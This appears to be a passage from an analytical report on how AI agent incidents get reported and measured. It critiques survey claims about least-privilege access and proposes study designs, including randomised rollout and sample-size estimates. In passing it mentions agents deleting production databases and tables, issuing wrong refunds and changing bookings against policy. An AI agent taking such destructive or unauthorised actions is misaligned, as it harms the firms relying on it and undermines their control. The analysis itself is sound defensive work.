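The best-documented cases come mainly from small firms and large companies. PocketOS's founder and Jason Lemkin, who was using Replit, posted about their losses themselves. Small firms have good reason to do this, because publicity may be their quickest way to get a supplier's attention. At Amazon and Meta, the information came from employees and internal documents. Large companies have many people who might talk to a journalist, and newspapers assign reporters to cover them.

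Public collections miss many incidents in which recovery worked, which makes the typical agent failure look more destructive than it is. If a regional insurer's agent deletes a table and an engineer restores the backup in twenty minutes, the company has no reason to tell anyone, and it has no founder with a large audience or reporter following it who might publicize the incident.

Whether harm gets counted also depends on the type of damage, because people notice a missing database but may never notice a wrong refund or a booking changed against policy. Halamish and Tokarev expect exposed data and weak access control to be particularly under-reported, because companies can quietly fix a permission or may never learn that a secret leaked.

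Public bug trackers add another bias. Several of Cyera's examples come from the GitHub page where users report problems with Claude Code. Developers know how to file reports there, but a clerk using an agent in a finance department usually has no equivalent page. A vendor that keeps its bug reports public will also seem to have more incidents than one that handles them privately.

Some reports exaggerate the number of incidents, as the first ones about the Swedish television series probably did. Under-reporting is probably the larger error overall, though nobody has measured either.

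### Companies with and without controls

The most direct comparison comes from Teleport's survey, in which 76% of organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that kept to least privilege. Teleport describes this as "4.5x fewer incidents", but it compared the share of organisations with any incident, not the number of incidents.

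Teleport doesn't print the size of each group, but other results allow an estimate. Seventy per cent of respondents said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. If these are the over-privileged group, the two rates combine to

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%,

which is close to the 59% of all respondents who had or suspected an incident. So the least-privilege group probably contained about 60 organisations, of which about ten reported an incident. A gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance. It does, however, include suspicions, since only 35% of all respondents had a confirmed incident.

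The comparison doesn't establish how much of the gap least privilege caused. Companies that use AI heavily are likely to grant it more access and also to have more incidents, because they run more agents. Suppose 70% of heavy users and 30% of light users have an incident, whatever access they grant. If heavy users make up 80% of the over-privileged group and 30% of the other group, the groups' incident rates will be 62% and 42%, a 20-point gap that access did not cause.

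Teleport's own results suggest that something like this happened. Organisations confident in their AI deployments reported incidents more than twice as often as the rest (72% against 33%), and confidence presumably doesn't cause incidents. Teleport doesn't report adjusting for such differences, whereas DORA's surveys adjust for the ones they measure. Hindsight could also widen the gap, because a security chief whose agent has just deleted something is more likely to say it had too much access.

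Extensive use alone could explain all 59 points only if it were very unevenly distributed. Narrower access should also have some effect, because an agent cannot successfully make a call that its token forbids. The survey therefore supports narrower access, but a company should not expect it to cut incidents by a factor of 4.5.

The comparison in Kiteworks' follow-up is weaker. Kiteworks scored organisations on 11 security controls and reports AI incident rates of 91% in the lowest tier and 34% in the highest, which contained only 32 organisations. It also reports AI incident rates of 75%, 78% and 84% for its three main regions, which cover 94% of the sample. These rates cannot average to the 64% it reports for all organisations using AI, so some of its "AI incident" rates probably include ordinary security incidents. The score also combines controls as different as data classification and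 board reporting, so readers cannot tell which one helped.

Other biases may hide some of the benefit of controls. Companies with better logs notice more incidents, and companies often add controls after something goes wrong. A single survey cannot separate these effects from the ones that exaggerate the benefit.

### What a good study would record

A useful study would fix its definition of an incident in advance, including a minimum loss, and then follow the same companies over time. For each agent, it would record:

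- the number of tasks and tool calls, and how many could change production data
- the permissions on each token, read from the target service rather than from a questionnaire
- the date on which each control took effect
- all incidents above the minimum loss, and near misses such as refunds rejected at the cap
- how long detection and recovery took, and what they cost
- incidents that people and ordinary software caused while doing the same work.

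The last item would help settle arguments like the one over Kiro. Researchers would also need to record how much freedom each agent has, as Pan and colleagues did in their study of agents in production, because an agent that stops after five steps has fewer chances to cause harm than one that runs all night.

A company could test a control by introducing it in random order. If its platform team plans to narrow the permissions on 1,000 agents' access tokens over a year, it can draw lots to decide which agents come first, then compare the early group with those that don't have the control yet. Every agent eventually gets the control, and the order doesn't depend on how heavily an agent is used or how cautious its manager is. The riskiest agents should get the control immediately and be left out of the comparison.

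Testing whether a control prevents rare losses takes a large sample. Suppose a control cuts the yearly chance of a major loss from 4% to 1%. A study would need to follow about 420 agents with the control and 420 without it for a full year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many comparable agents, so most would have to pool their records through an insurer or a regulator. Near misses are more frequent, so studying them would produce a result sooner, but a control that prevents many small errors might do little to prevent a rare, very large loss.
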